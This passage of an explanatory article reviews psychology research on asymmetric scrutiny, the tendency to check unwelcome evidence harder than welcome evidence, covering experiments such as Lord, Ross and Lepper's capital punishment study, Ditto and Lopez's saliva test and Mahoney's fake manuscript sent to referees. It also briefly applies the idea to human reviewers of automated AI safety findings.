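# Asymmetric Scrutiny of Welcome and Unwelcome Evidence

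## What does it mean to check unwelcome evidence harder?

Asymmetric scrutiny is the tendency to check evidence harder when its conclusion is unwelcome than when it is welcome, even though the evidence is equally good. A finding is welcome if the person judging it wants its conclusion to be true, and unwelcome if they don't. Francis Bacon described this tendency in 1620, writing that people who have settled on an opinion explain away the examples against it by drawing fine distinctions. Psychologists now treat it as part of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

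In a 1989 experiment, B. R. Sherman and Ziva Kunda gave people a detailed description of a medical study. One version said the study had found that caffeine speeds the progress of a serious disease, and the other said that caffeine slows it. Heavy caffeine consumers had a reason to dislike the first result, and people who consumed little had a reason to dislike the second. As Kunda recounts in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), readers who faced the unwelcome result were less persuaded, rated the methods as less sound and listed fewer methodological strengths. They gave lower ratings to the sample size, the reliability of patients' self-reports and even the prestige of the research institutions.

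Each group of readers included some people who disliked the result and some who did not, so the gap cannot be explained by one group being fussier in general. A weak method cannot explain it either. The experiment does not show whether readers marked the study down because they wanted it to be wrong or because they already thought it improbable. The difference was also more modest than the phrase "waved through" suggests. All the readers noticed which parts of the method were strong and which were weak, and those who disliked the result still judged the strong parts to be strong, though less so than the others did.

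The definition needs the condition that the welcome and unwelcome evidence be equally good. Without it, a reader who rejects bad studies and accepts good ones would count as biased whenever the bad studies were the unwelcome ones. Ditto and his colleagues (2019) include the same condition when they describe political bias as judging "otherwise identical information" more favourably when it supports one's own side.

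### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda distinguishes two kinds of goals people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one conclusion more attractive, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Directional goals usually come from a stake the participant already has in the answer, such as a caffeine habit or a political commitment.

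Kunda argues that accuracy goals and directional goals both influence which beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use the rules they consider most appropriate, while those with a directional goal use the rules most likely to yield the conclusion they want. To justify that conclusion, they search memory for facts and principles that support it. They accept the conclusion if they can build a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer, and otherwise give it up. They don't notice that their search was selective, or that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

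Checking unwelcome evidence harder feels like ordinary good method. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and one concluding that it does not. Participants criticised the study that went against their view for its small sample, non-random selection or missing controls. These are sound objections to raise, but whether participants raised them depended on the study's conclusion. The two studies did use different methods, as Kunda notes, but a real difference in quality should have led supporters and opponents to favour the same study.

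Researchers have come to define motivated reasoning more narrowly since 1990. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, observe that all reasoning is motivated in a loose sense, since people always want something from it, if only the truth. The term now usually refers to situations in which directional goals are strong, outweigh accuracy goals and push people towards a biased conclusion as they handle information. Some researchers place the two kinds of goal at opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other. Hutmacher and colleagues reject this because people can hold several goals at once, including contradictory ones.

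The disagreement matters in practice because, if the goals are separate, a reviewer can be conscientious without being even-handed. Kunda describes some evidence for this from a 1986 study, in which Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto gave people arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. Those who cared most about the issue engaged more thoroughly with both sides, but a higher share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments was unfavourable. Kunda calls the result only suggestive, since the people who cared most also held more extreme attitudes to begin with.

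### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested in 1991 that people ask different questions of claims they like and claims they dislike, and he restated the idea a decade later with Dawson and Regan in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. When people like a claim, they tend to ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?" That test is easy to pass, because all but the most outlandish claims have some support, and people can stop searching once they find a little. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?" Hardly any body of evidence passes that test, because there is nearly always some objection to the sample, the analysis or the population, and a person who keeps looking will probably find it.

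Dawson and colleagues tested the idea with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Participants see one side of four cards and must choose which ones to turn over to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". The right choice is the cards showing P and not-Q, since only those two could prove the rule false. Typically about 20% of people succeed, and most people forget the not-Q card.

In the experimenters' first study, 44 Cornell undergraduates filled in a questionnaire that classified them as high or low in "emotional lability", the strength and changeability of their emotions. Each student then tested the rule that everyone in one of those categories dies early. Of the students whose rule was about their own category, 46% picked the right two cards, compared with 10% of those whose rule was about the other category.

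In this small study of students, the unwelcome rule made people reason better. The comfortable group performed about as badly as people generally do on this puzzle, which suggests that the threat raised performance in one group and that comfort did little to lower it in the other. People who check unwelcome evidence harder are therefore not necessarily checking it too hard. Sometimes they give it the scrutiny every claim should get, and their mistake is checking welcome claims too little.

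### Choosing evidence, judging it and stopping

Asymmetric scrutiny concerns only how people judge the quality of evidence they already have and when they stop checking it. Discussions of bias often fail to distinguish these from a third activity, choosing which evidence to look at.

Choosing what to read is a separate habit from checking unwelcome evidence harder, and researchers can measure the two separately. Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants who could choose the source of the arguments they read sought out ones that confirmed their view. When they read arguments on both sides, they argued against the contrary ones and accepted the supporting ones uncritically. A person could easily have one habit without the other. For example, someone whose job is to read every report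 that arrives can't choose among them, but can still read some less critically than others.

Selective reading is also the harder of the two habits to interpret. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people sometimes seek out opposing material to monitor the other side or prepare a rebuttal, so both seeking and avoiding unwelcome evidence can be signs of motivated reasoning. They regard the evaluation of evidence as the clearest case of motivated reasoning, and it is also the one researchers have studied most.

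Judging and stopping are easier to confuse, because people usually do them together. Jeng describes an episode that shows the difference in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of light pressure, and their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later rechecked the data and found that Nichols and Hull had used a wrong value for the mechanical equivalent of heat, taken some logarithms to the wrong base, and made mistakes with units and conversion factors. After these errors were corrected, the result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks it reasonable to suppose that Nichols and Hull were happy to publish once the numbers agreed, and would have rechecked their arithmetic if similar errors had pushed the result away from the theory.

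That is a conjecture about what two people would have done, but the mechanism it describes requires no unfair judgement. On Jeng's reading, Nichols and Hull never looked for a bad logarithm because nothing in the answer prompted them to. A rule such as "check until the result looks right" is enough to produce asymmetric scrutiny, even if every individual check is honest.

Psychologists disagree about whether motivation matters more by changing the kind of thinking people do or the amount. Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish these two accounts. Kunda holds the first. On the second, people accept welcome information quickly and analyze unwelcome information at length. The accounts are compatible, and nobody has yet found a clean way to measure how much each effect contributes.

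### How researchers measure scrutiny

Scrutiny happens mostly in people's heads, so experimenters have to infer it from behavior, most simply from how long people spend on an argument. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with what they already believed. But time alone can't distinguish checking from puzzlement, since an argument against a familiar position may just take longer to follow.

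Counting the flaws that people find is a more direct measure of how hard they check. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, describe an experiment with reports on caffeine and health in which the most threatened readers tried hardest to find flaws and found the most. But a count gives a fatal error and a quibble the same weight. Hutmacher and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a study has no correct number of weaknesses, so when two readers' counts differ, the counts alone don't show which reader is wrong. Researchers can get around this by planting a known flaw and recording who catches it.

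Quality ratings have the same problem, since a study has no true score on a scale from "weak" to "strong". A gap between ratings could mean that people undervalue unwelcome studies, overvalue welcome ones, or both. A reader might also give a low rating out of dislike, without checking anything. But Molden and Higgins report that people judged unfavourable evidence much less critically when experimenters prevented them from putting extra mental effort into it, so at least part of the harshness seems to come from that effort.

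Requests for a retest are the most direct sign of when somebody stops checking, because they record a decision, whereas ratings record an opinion. They miss any checking that does not involve a new test, and they depend heavily on how much money or effort a second test takes. If it takes none, nearly everyone may ask for one, so requests would not show the difference between welcome and unwelcome results.

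Finally, researchers can ask how much evidence a person demands before accepting a claim, or which standard of proof the person thinks is appropriate. Dawson and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people who wanted to reject a claim endorsed a version of the "must I" standard and people who wanted to accept it endorsed a version of "can I". But people may not apply the standard they endorse, and someone can demand a lot of evidence and then read it badly.

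Each measure has different weaknesses, so agreement between several is stronger evidence than a large effect on one. Edwards and Smith used three measures and found that participants took longer over arguments they disagreed with, produced more refutations of them and then rated them as weaker. It is hard to see how puzzlement alone would produce all three results.

### Prior beliefs and error rates

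A prior belief is how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence. It differs from a wish, since a smoker can want cigarettes to be harmless and still be fairly sure that they are not. Prior-driven scrutiny is extra checking because a result is improbable given what the person already believes. Desire-driven scrutiny is extra checking because the person wants the result to be false.

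A reviewer's flaw-detection rate is the share of flawed findings whose flaw the reviewer catches, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound findings the reviewer wrongly rejects. More checking tends to raise both. Suppose that one careful reading has a 30% chance of catching the flaw in a flawed finding and a 5% chance of leading the reviewer to reject a sound one. The reviewer reads welcome findings once and unwelcome findings up to three times, and rejects a finding at the first objection. If the readings are independent, the rates are as follows.

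| | Welcome finding, one reading | Unwelcome finding, up to three readings |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw-detection rate | 30% | 66% |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 14% |

The reviewer in this example reads every page in the same way but reads unwelcome findings more times. As a result, the reviewer accepts 70% of flawed welcome findings and 34% of flawed unwelcome ones, and wrongly rejects sound unwelcome findings almost three times as often as sound welcome ones.

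The same question arises for a newer kind of evidence, the automated safety finding. This is a claim that an AI model is safe or unsafe in some respect, produced mainly by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Agents might write several hundred test requests, put them to the model, grade the answers and conclude, for instance, that the model does not help users break into computer networks. Somebody at the developer then has to accept the conclusion, order another run or look for a fault in the grading, and a developer that hopes to release the model has a reason to prefer a finding that it is safe. The expectation that reviewers will scrutinize these findings asymmetrically is an inference from experiments on people who judged medical studies, political arguments and card puzzles. The problem could be worse for automated findings, because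 a reviewer who dislikes one can often have the agents run the test again, while readers of the caffeine study had a single description to judge and could not order a new experiment. Much more may therefore depend on when the reviewer decides to stop.

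## Do people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike?

People usually demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike, although the average difference is modest and varies widely between experiments. Nearly all the evidence comes from Americans, many of them students, judging material on subjects that experimenters chose because people care about them.

### Judging a study by its conclusion

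In the best-known experiment, Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and invited back 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one with evidence that the death penalty deters murder and one with evidence that it does not. One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. Students then rated how well each study had been conducted, from −8 to 8.

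Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and reported the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| How well conducted was the study? | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
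| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

Both sides of the death penalty debate preferred the study that agreed with them, by 3.1 and 1.8 points in 1979 and by 3.2 and 2.8 points in 2014. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. The gap persisted even though the participants were Stanford students in 1979 and online volunteers in 2014. The overall level of the ratings did change. In 1979 opponents of the death penalty gave slightly negative marks even to the study that agreed with them, while in 2014 supporters gave slightly positive marks even to the study that disagreed with them. So the 1979 opponents were critical of both studies, and more critical of the one that contradicted them, rather than accepting whatever suited them.

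People who cite the experiment rarely mention that it asked students twice how far a study had changed their view. Students answered first after seeing a card that gave only the study's result, and again after reading about its method and criticisms of it. When opponents of the death penalty had seen only the result of the study that found deterrence, they reported moving 0.4 of a point towards supporting the death penalty. After reading the details, they reported having moved 0.9 of a point away from it. Supporters who read the contrary study reported moving 0.7 of a point towards the opposing side after seeing the result, but 0.7 of a point towards their own side after reading the details. So the students gave the unwelcome result some weight until they read about the study's method and the criticisms of it.

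That is fairly direct evidence of uneven scrutiny, but the experimenters supplied the faults, so students did not have to look for them. The experiment therefore measures how much weight people give to criticisms they are shown. The sample of people with strong views was also small, and the experimenters assigned students to conditions by session instead of individually. Finally, a student who already thought deterrence improbable had some reason to doubt a study that found it, regardless of what the student wanted to be true.

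### When people stop looking

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments in 1992 that tested how much evidence people want before they reach a conclusion. In one, participants decided which of two students was more intelligent, and expected to work closely with the one they chose. They received information a piece at a time and could stop when they felt sure. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable student was the less intelligent of the two than to decide that he was the more intelligent. The psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted by Decision Science News in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, says that participants who liked a student turned over card after card in search of something good, while those who disliked him turned over a few and stopped.

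An obvious weakness of this experiment is that people may already assume that someone unpleasant is also not very bright, and so need fewer cards to reach that conclusion.

The other two experiments used a medical test, and their results are harder to explain away this way. Ditto and Lopez told participants that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched to see whether it turned green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

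Participants who hoped for green waited much longer to accept that the test had finished. People with the bad result were also more likely to test themselves again. They listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and they rated it as less accurate.

Prudence is at least as good a reason to repeat a test after a reassuring result as after an alarming one. If the deficiency is dangerous, missing it is probably worse than a false alarm, and a person worried about that mistake would retest the *good* result. Participants may also have felt healthy and so found the bad result surprising. Ditto and his colleagues, in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), count the 1992 work among experiments that addressed this possibility by equating prior beliefs across the conditions.

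The saliva experiments resemble workplace decisions about evidence more than most experiments do, because participants showed the asymmetry through their actions, by waiting and using a second strip.

### What people do with the extra time

Edwards and Smith tested whether people use the extra time they spend on an unwelcome argument to refute it. They also widened the range of topics to seven, in case the death penalty was atypical. They picked issues that divided opinion about evenly in a survey of 112 University of Michigan students, 54 of whom took part in the experiment some weeks later.

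Each student read 14 short arguments, one on each side of every issue. One was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people may be sentenced to death. Students were asked to judge only how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and were explicitly told that this was a different question from whether the conclusion was true.

The students did not keep the two questions separate. On five of the seven issues, those with strong views rated the argument they disagreed with about half as strong as the one they agreed with, and they took longer to read it. On the other two issues, death sentences for minors and checks on blood alcohol levels, neither difference was reliable. Edwards and Smith note that the arguments on these issues had received low strength ratings to begin with, so perhaps the students saw no need to search them for faults.

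The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the two conclusions. Two judges who did not know the writers' beliefs sorted the thoughts into those that supported the conclusion and those that attacked it. On the same five issues, people who disagreed with a conclusion wrote significantly more attacks on it than people who agreed with it. They wrote reliably more thoughts in total on only three issues. At this stage the students saw the conclusion without its premise, so their lists record the objections that came easily to mind and may not match what they thought while reading.

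Edwards and Smith used the thought lists to choose between two explanations. The students produced more thoughts about disagreeable conclusions than about agreeable ones, which suggests that a contrary argument sets off a deliberate search for material against it and an agreeable one does not. If people simply remembered more material on their own side, both kinds of conclusion should have brought up about equal numbers of thoughts, since the same memories are available for both. Edwards and Smith's explanation does not include a wish to undermine the argument. They left open whether such a wish starts the search, although they found that the size and form of the bias depended on whether people had emotional conviction about the issue.

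### A puzzle that people solve better when they dislike the answer

Ratings of a study or an argument cannot show whether the harsh readers or the lenient ones were mistaken, because there is no correct rating. Dawson and colleagues used the Wason selection task, which has a correct answer.

In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule does not say that consonants must have odd numbers. People who choose the 4 are looking for a card that could fit the rule instead of one that could break it.

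The students in the early-death experiment did much better when the rule threatened them, but they had been told to pick exactly two cards, which makes the puzzle easier. Dawson and colleagues dropped that instruction in a further experiment with 80 Cornell undergraduates. They asked each student to think of a well-known stereotype about a group they belonged to, then turned one student's stereotype into a rule, such as "all women are bad drivers", for everybody in the session to test. Some students were therefore testing a rule about their own group, while others were testing a rule about a group they didn't belong to.

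Of the 31 students who tested an insulting rule about their own group, 52% chose the right cards, compared with 16% of the 25 who tested an insulting rule about another group. Success rates were similarly low for flattering rules, at 14% when the rule was about the student's own group and 20% when it was about another.

The flattering rules tested whether familiarity explained the result. People know the stereotypes of their own group well, which might make puzzles about them easier, but familiarity should then have helped with the flattering rules too, and it did not. The groups are small, though (20% of the last one is two students). A student who has heard an insult all her life has also probably collected counterexamples to it, including herself, and these could point her to the right card without any wish to disprove the insult.

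The result is striking because little else helps much. Dawson and colleagues report that people offered money try hard and still fail. Instructions to look for violations of the rule bring modest gains, and when one team combined such instructions with a story that cast doubt on the rule, about 35% of people found the right answer. Among Dawson's students who disliked the rule, about 50% did. The comparison is loose because the students and the versions of the task were different. But it suggests that wanting something specific to be false helps more than a general desire to be right, at least on a problem that is solved by looking for the exception.

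The students thought "this can't be right" and looked for evidence against the puzzle's rule, but Dawson and colleagues do not think they learned any logic. There is no reason to expect them to do better on the next puzzle if its rule is neutral. In other work by the same researchers, people who did not want to accept a claim still tended to accept it after examining the evidence and finding it solid.

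### Political arguments and the people who know most about them

Taber and Lodge suspected that the arguments in earlier experiments had been too mild to provoke people. They took their own arguments from organizations that campaign on gun control and affirmative action, such as the National Rifle Association, and edited them to match in length and complexity. They ran two experiments at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students. Each student rated four arguments for a policy and four against it, from 0 to 100, after being told repeatedly to set their feelings aside.

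In both experiments, students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, on affirmative action and on gun control. The bias was generally largest among those who did best on a 17-question test of political knowledge. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of the students were clearly biased, while the least knowledgeable third showed no reliable bias. The difference was smaller on gun control, and in the first experiment the least knowledgeable students were as biased on that issue as the most knowledgeable.

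On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was four to seven seconds, or 25% to 50% of the reading time, among knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes. Students who knew little and cared little spent longer on arguments they agreed with.

In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. They wrote more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of it was hostile. In a fair number of comments, students said only that they disliked the argument, which means they rejected it without checking it. The more knowledgeable students wrote more comments, and their comments were more lopsided. Taber and Lodge conclude that knowledge gives people the means to defend their views, and that people who know little show less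 bias because they lack those means. That is plausible, but the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, and each comparison rests on about 20 students in each third.

A more serious difficulty is that the arguments for gun control differed from the arguments against it. Somebody may support gun control because she finds that kind of argument stronger, in which case her judgment of the arguments caused her attitude, rather than the reverse. Matching the arguments for length doesn't address this. Ruling it out requires an experiment in which the same material supports one conclusion for some people and the opposite conclusion for others.

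### How large is the effect?

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018), Ditto, Liu and colleagues pooled 51 experiments of that kind, with 18,815 American participants. They left out Taber and Lodge's for the reason just given. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical material that the experimenters had altered only to suit one side or the other. Sometimes the experimenters changed the result of a study, and sometimes they kept a policy the same and changed the party that supported it.

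The overall correlation between how well the material suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280), where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of congenial and uncongenial material therefore differ by about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who judged the congenial version of something will rate it higher than a randomly chosen person who judged the uncongenial version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Whether the material was congenial accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings, and other factors account for the rest.

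The figure for liberals was 0.235 and for conservatives 0.255, too close to tell apart.

This average can mislead because results varied between experiments. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a particular setting could lie anywhere from 0.003, which is practically nothing, to 0.486. They tested whether the topic, the type of participant or the kind of material explained the spread, and none did. The 1979 experiment on capital punishment found an effect of 0.643, the second largest of the 51, so people who know the subject through that experiment will overestimate the usual effect.

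The nine unpublished experiments also found smaller effects, averaging 0.139 compared with 0.266 for the 42 published ones. A statistical test for missing studies found no sign of any, but this difference is a reason to suspect that 0.245 is somewhat high.

Only 16 of the 51 experiments asked people to judge scientific evidence. The rest concerned policies or the conduct of politicians, and approving of your own party's policy is different from being lenient towards a study. The 16 experiments on scientific evidence averaged 0.268, slightly above the others, so the pooled figure does not depend on that kind of party loyalty.

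In *False Equivalence* (2019), Baron and Jost objected mainly to the claim that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that the experimenters had picked issues likely to provoke both sides equally, which made a finding of equal bias almost inevitable. They also argued that favouring evidence that fits your prior beliefs can be rational, and that psychologists are too eager to find the two sides equivalent.

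Ditto and colleagues replied that most of the experimenters had not been comparing liberals with conservatives, so they had no reason to arrange an equal result. The issues ranged from abortion to tax and medical marijuana, and no complete list of political disputes exists from which to take a fair sample. They also argued that a fair test should provoke both sides equally, since people with equally strong preferences can still differ in how far they let those preferences affect their judgement. On rationality, they answered that they had counted only judgements of the material itself and had excluded experiments that measured only people's general opinions afterwards. They accepted that psychologists should watch for political bias in either direction in their own work.

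The reply seems adequate on the comparison between left and right. But the complaint about the choice of issues has another consequence, which neither side emphasizes. If experimenters choose issues that people feel strongly about, the average effect they find will probably be too high for issues that most people care little about.

### Do people become more extreme?

Lord and colleagues also concluded in 1979 that reading the same mixed evidence had polarized their subjects, and this conclusion became at least as famous as their first. After reading one study on each side, supporters of the death penalty reported supporting it more, by 1.5 points, and opponents reported opposing it more, by 1.7. If mixed evidence generally has this effect, giving both sides of a dispute the same research will push them further apart.

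The finding that mixed evidence makes people more extreme has held up much less well than the finding that they rate evidence in a biased way. The Stanford students in the 1979 experiment had reported how much they *thought* their views had changed, and people may well be bad at judging this. When researchers measure the attitude itself before and after the reading, the shift tends to disappear. Guess and Coppock write that no replication of the experiment with this more direct measure has found people growing more extreme. Their own participants did report such a shift when asked the old question, and a much larger one than the Stanford students had reported. In four experiments by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), readers judged essays on controversial issues in a strongly biased way, and those who read about capital punishment again reported moving further towards their own side.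 Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that people sometimes become more extreme after mixed evidence, but not often. They also distinguished this change from starting out neutral and ending up with a moderate opinion, which earlier work had treated as the same thing.

Guess and Coppock also think the original design was flawed. Every student in 1979 read the same mixed pair of studies, so there was no comparison group. In their larger experiment, they randomly varied how many studies on each side people read. Among people with moderate views, each additional study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about the same amount. People with extreme views also moved in the direction of the evidence, though those estimates are less certain. Opinions about the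 death penalty itself moved less than beliefs about deterrence.

People can mark a study down unfairly and still move towards its conclusion, because they may still give it some weight. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then reads a sound study whose result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An even-handed reader should go up to 50%. A reader who dislikes the claim and treats the result as only twice as likely if the claim is true goes up to 33%.

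The same arithmetic makes the lack of polarization puzzling. Suppose both readers now see an equally good study against the claim. The even-handed reader returns to 20%. The other reader gives this welcome study its full weight and drops to 11%, so balanced evidence has made that reader's view more extreme. If people discounted unwelcome studies as heavily in their beliefs as they do in their ratings, polarization should be common. Either people discount unwelcome evidence less in their beliefs than in their ratings, or the usual questions are too coarse to detect the change in belief.

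Taber and Lodge favour the second explanation. A single question leaves people who already hold an extreme view little or no room to become more extreme, so Taber and Lodge used a six-question scale and found polarization in some of their students. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third held views about 27% more extreme after rating the arguments. The evidence is limited, since it comes from 44 students in the two experiments combined, and some of the other results in the same analysis pass only a lenient test of significance. But the polarization appeared in the students whose ratings of the arguments had been most lopsided, and not in those who had rated the two sides evenly.

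## Do peer reviewers find more faults in results that contradict them?

Peer reviewers probably do find more faults in results that contradict their views, but there is little direct evidence. A peer reviewer, or referee, is a researcher who checks a manuscript for faults and advises a journal's editor whether to publish it. Several experiments have found that scientists rate a study's methods higher when they agree with its result. Far fewer experiments have counted the real errors that referees catch, and the best-known count was possible only because of a typing mistake.

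### Behaviourists and an unwelcome result

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested 75 referees of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The journal promoted behaviourist psychology, which uses rewards and other consequences to try to change what people do. Critics at the time argued that children rewarded for an activity lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this and said that rewards often increase interest.

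Mahoney wrote a manuscript about an invented experiment on how rewards affect children's interest in an activity. Some preschool children won toy prizes for solving more puzzles over four weeks, others could play with the same puzzles without prizes, and a third group had no puzzles. Six weeks after the prizes ended, the children could all play freely again, and the researchers supposedly recorded how interested they still were. In the congenial version, the results favoured rewards. For the contrary version, Mahoney swapped the data of the children who had won prizes with the data of those who had played without them. The introduction, methods and references stayed the same, and the contrary result was exactly as large and as clear.

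Another group of referees received a manuscript that stopped after the methods section. The remaining two groups saw mixed results that could be interpreted either way, because one curve was higher but falling. One group's manuscript had a discussion section that sided with the behaviourists, and the other's sided with the critics.

Mahoney randomly assigned the referees to versions and received 67 reviews. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 6. For recommendations, 0 means reject, 2 means accept with major revisions, 4 means accept with minor revisions and 6 means accept.

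| | Congenial results | Contrary results | No results | Mixed results, congenial discussion | Mixed results, contrary discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
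| Pointed out the accidental error | 25% | 71.4% | 35.7% | 53.8% | 28.6% |

Referees rated the same methods 4.2 when the results agreed with their views and 2.4 when the results contradicted them. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 for the version they agreed with, closer to minor than to major revisions, and 1.8 for the version that contradicted them, slightly worse than major revisions. All five groups thought the topic highly relevant, so the referees who disliked the result did not dismiss the question.

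One referee of the congenial version called it "a very fine study" and assumed that the missing discussion section could not be far wrong. A referee of the contrary version saw so many problems that "it is difficult to decide where to begin". The referees put effort into their reviews. One sent back a statistical analysis of the invented data, done by hand, and another wrote almost 2,000 words.

Among referees who read clear results, ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with recommendations, so the two were almost the same judgement. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which a referee's general impression of the manuscript influences every rating. If he was right, a low mark for the methods is poor evidence that the referee examined them closely.

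The size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence intervals in Mahoney's paper are wrong, because each is centred on the test statistic instead of the difference between the two averages. A recalculation from the averages and standard deviations puts the gap in methods ratings between almost nothing and about 3.6 points. A test across all five versions found no reliable difference in methods ratings.

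Mahoney also had to guess his referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. He was probably right about most of them, but one referee who was shown no results wrote that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children did *worse*.

The referees who saw no results provide a rough baseline. Their recommendations averaged 3.4, about the same as for the congenial version, which suggests that contrary results harmed the manuscript more than congenial results helped it. But these referees' ratings of the methods fell about halfway between those for the congenial and contrary versions, and they may have given an unfinished manuscript the benefit of the doubt. Mahoney suggested that journals might ask referees to judge a study without its results, a remedy that *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* also considers.

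### The error that Mahoney made by accident

Mahoney's methods section stated that the researchers had randomly divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children. Mahoney had overlooked the mistake, but it gave him an unplanned test. Of the referees who read results that agreed with their views, 25% pointed out the mistake, compared with 71.4% of those who read results that contradicted their views.

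This is better evidence of uneven checking than the ratings are, because the error was really there.

The percentages imply that 3 of 12 referees caught the error in the congenial version and 10 of 14 caught it in the contrary version. If the results made no difference to whether referees noticed the error, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.047 by Fisher's exact test, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. If one more referee had caught the error in the congenial version, making 4 of 12, the probability would have been about 0.11, and the experiment's most direct finding would not have been statistically significant.

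The mixed-results groups also do not fit well with the theory that dislike makes referees look harder. If that were true, the referees who liked their manuscript least would have caught the error most often. Those who read mixed results recommended rejection more firmly than anyone else, yet only 11 of 27 pointed out the error. Among them, 7 of the 13 who read a discussion favourable to behaviourism caught it, compared with 4 of the 14 who read an unfavourable one. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

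Perhaps the ambiguous data gave these referees an obvious reason to reject the manuscript, so they felt no need to check the number of children. That would fit the idea that people stop checking once they have what they need, but Mahoney's data can't confirm it. The count also includes only errors that referees mentioned. A referee who liked the study might have noticed the eight children, assumed it was a typing mistake and left it out of the review, out of leniency rather than carelessness.

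### Did the referees agree with each other?

Mahoney also concluded that referees hardly agreed with each other. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when referees of the same manuscript agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than referees of different manuscripts do. It was −0.07 for the relevance of the topic, 0.03 for the methods and 0.30 for the recommendation. The referees had predicted correlations of about 0.7.

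The two lowest figures are less damning than they look. They match the result of a standard formula that treats the five versions as the manuscripts under comparison:

agreement = (F − 1) / (F + n − 1)

Here F is the variation between versions divided by the variation among referees of the same version, and n is the average number of referees per version. For the methods, F was 1.35 and n was about 12.6, which gives 0.03. But every version had the same introduction and methods, so this measure would have been close to zero for relevance and methods even if unbiased referees had given nearly identical ratings. The figure for recommendations is higher, at 0.30, because the results swayed all the referees of the same version in the same direction.

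The 14 referees of the contrary version disagreed widely about its methods, though ratings of the topic's relevance were mostly high. Their methods ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, had a standard deviation of 2.4. It would have been about 3 if half had chosen the lowest mark and half the highest. An author could get a generous or a harsh referee whether or not the result was welcome.

### Scientists on both sides of a dispute

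In the first experiment of *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) shaped the participants' beliefs himself. He gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences false background material that pushed them towards or away from a hypothesis, some more strongly than others, as *Effect of interpretive bias on research evidence* describes. The students then evaluated two experiments that they believed were genuine.

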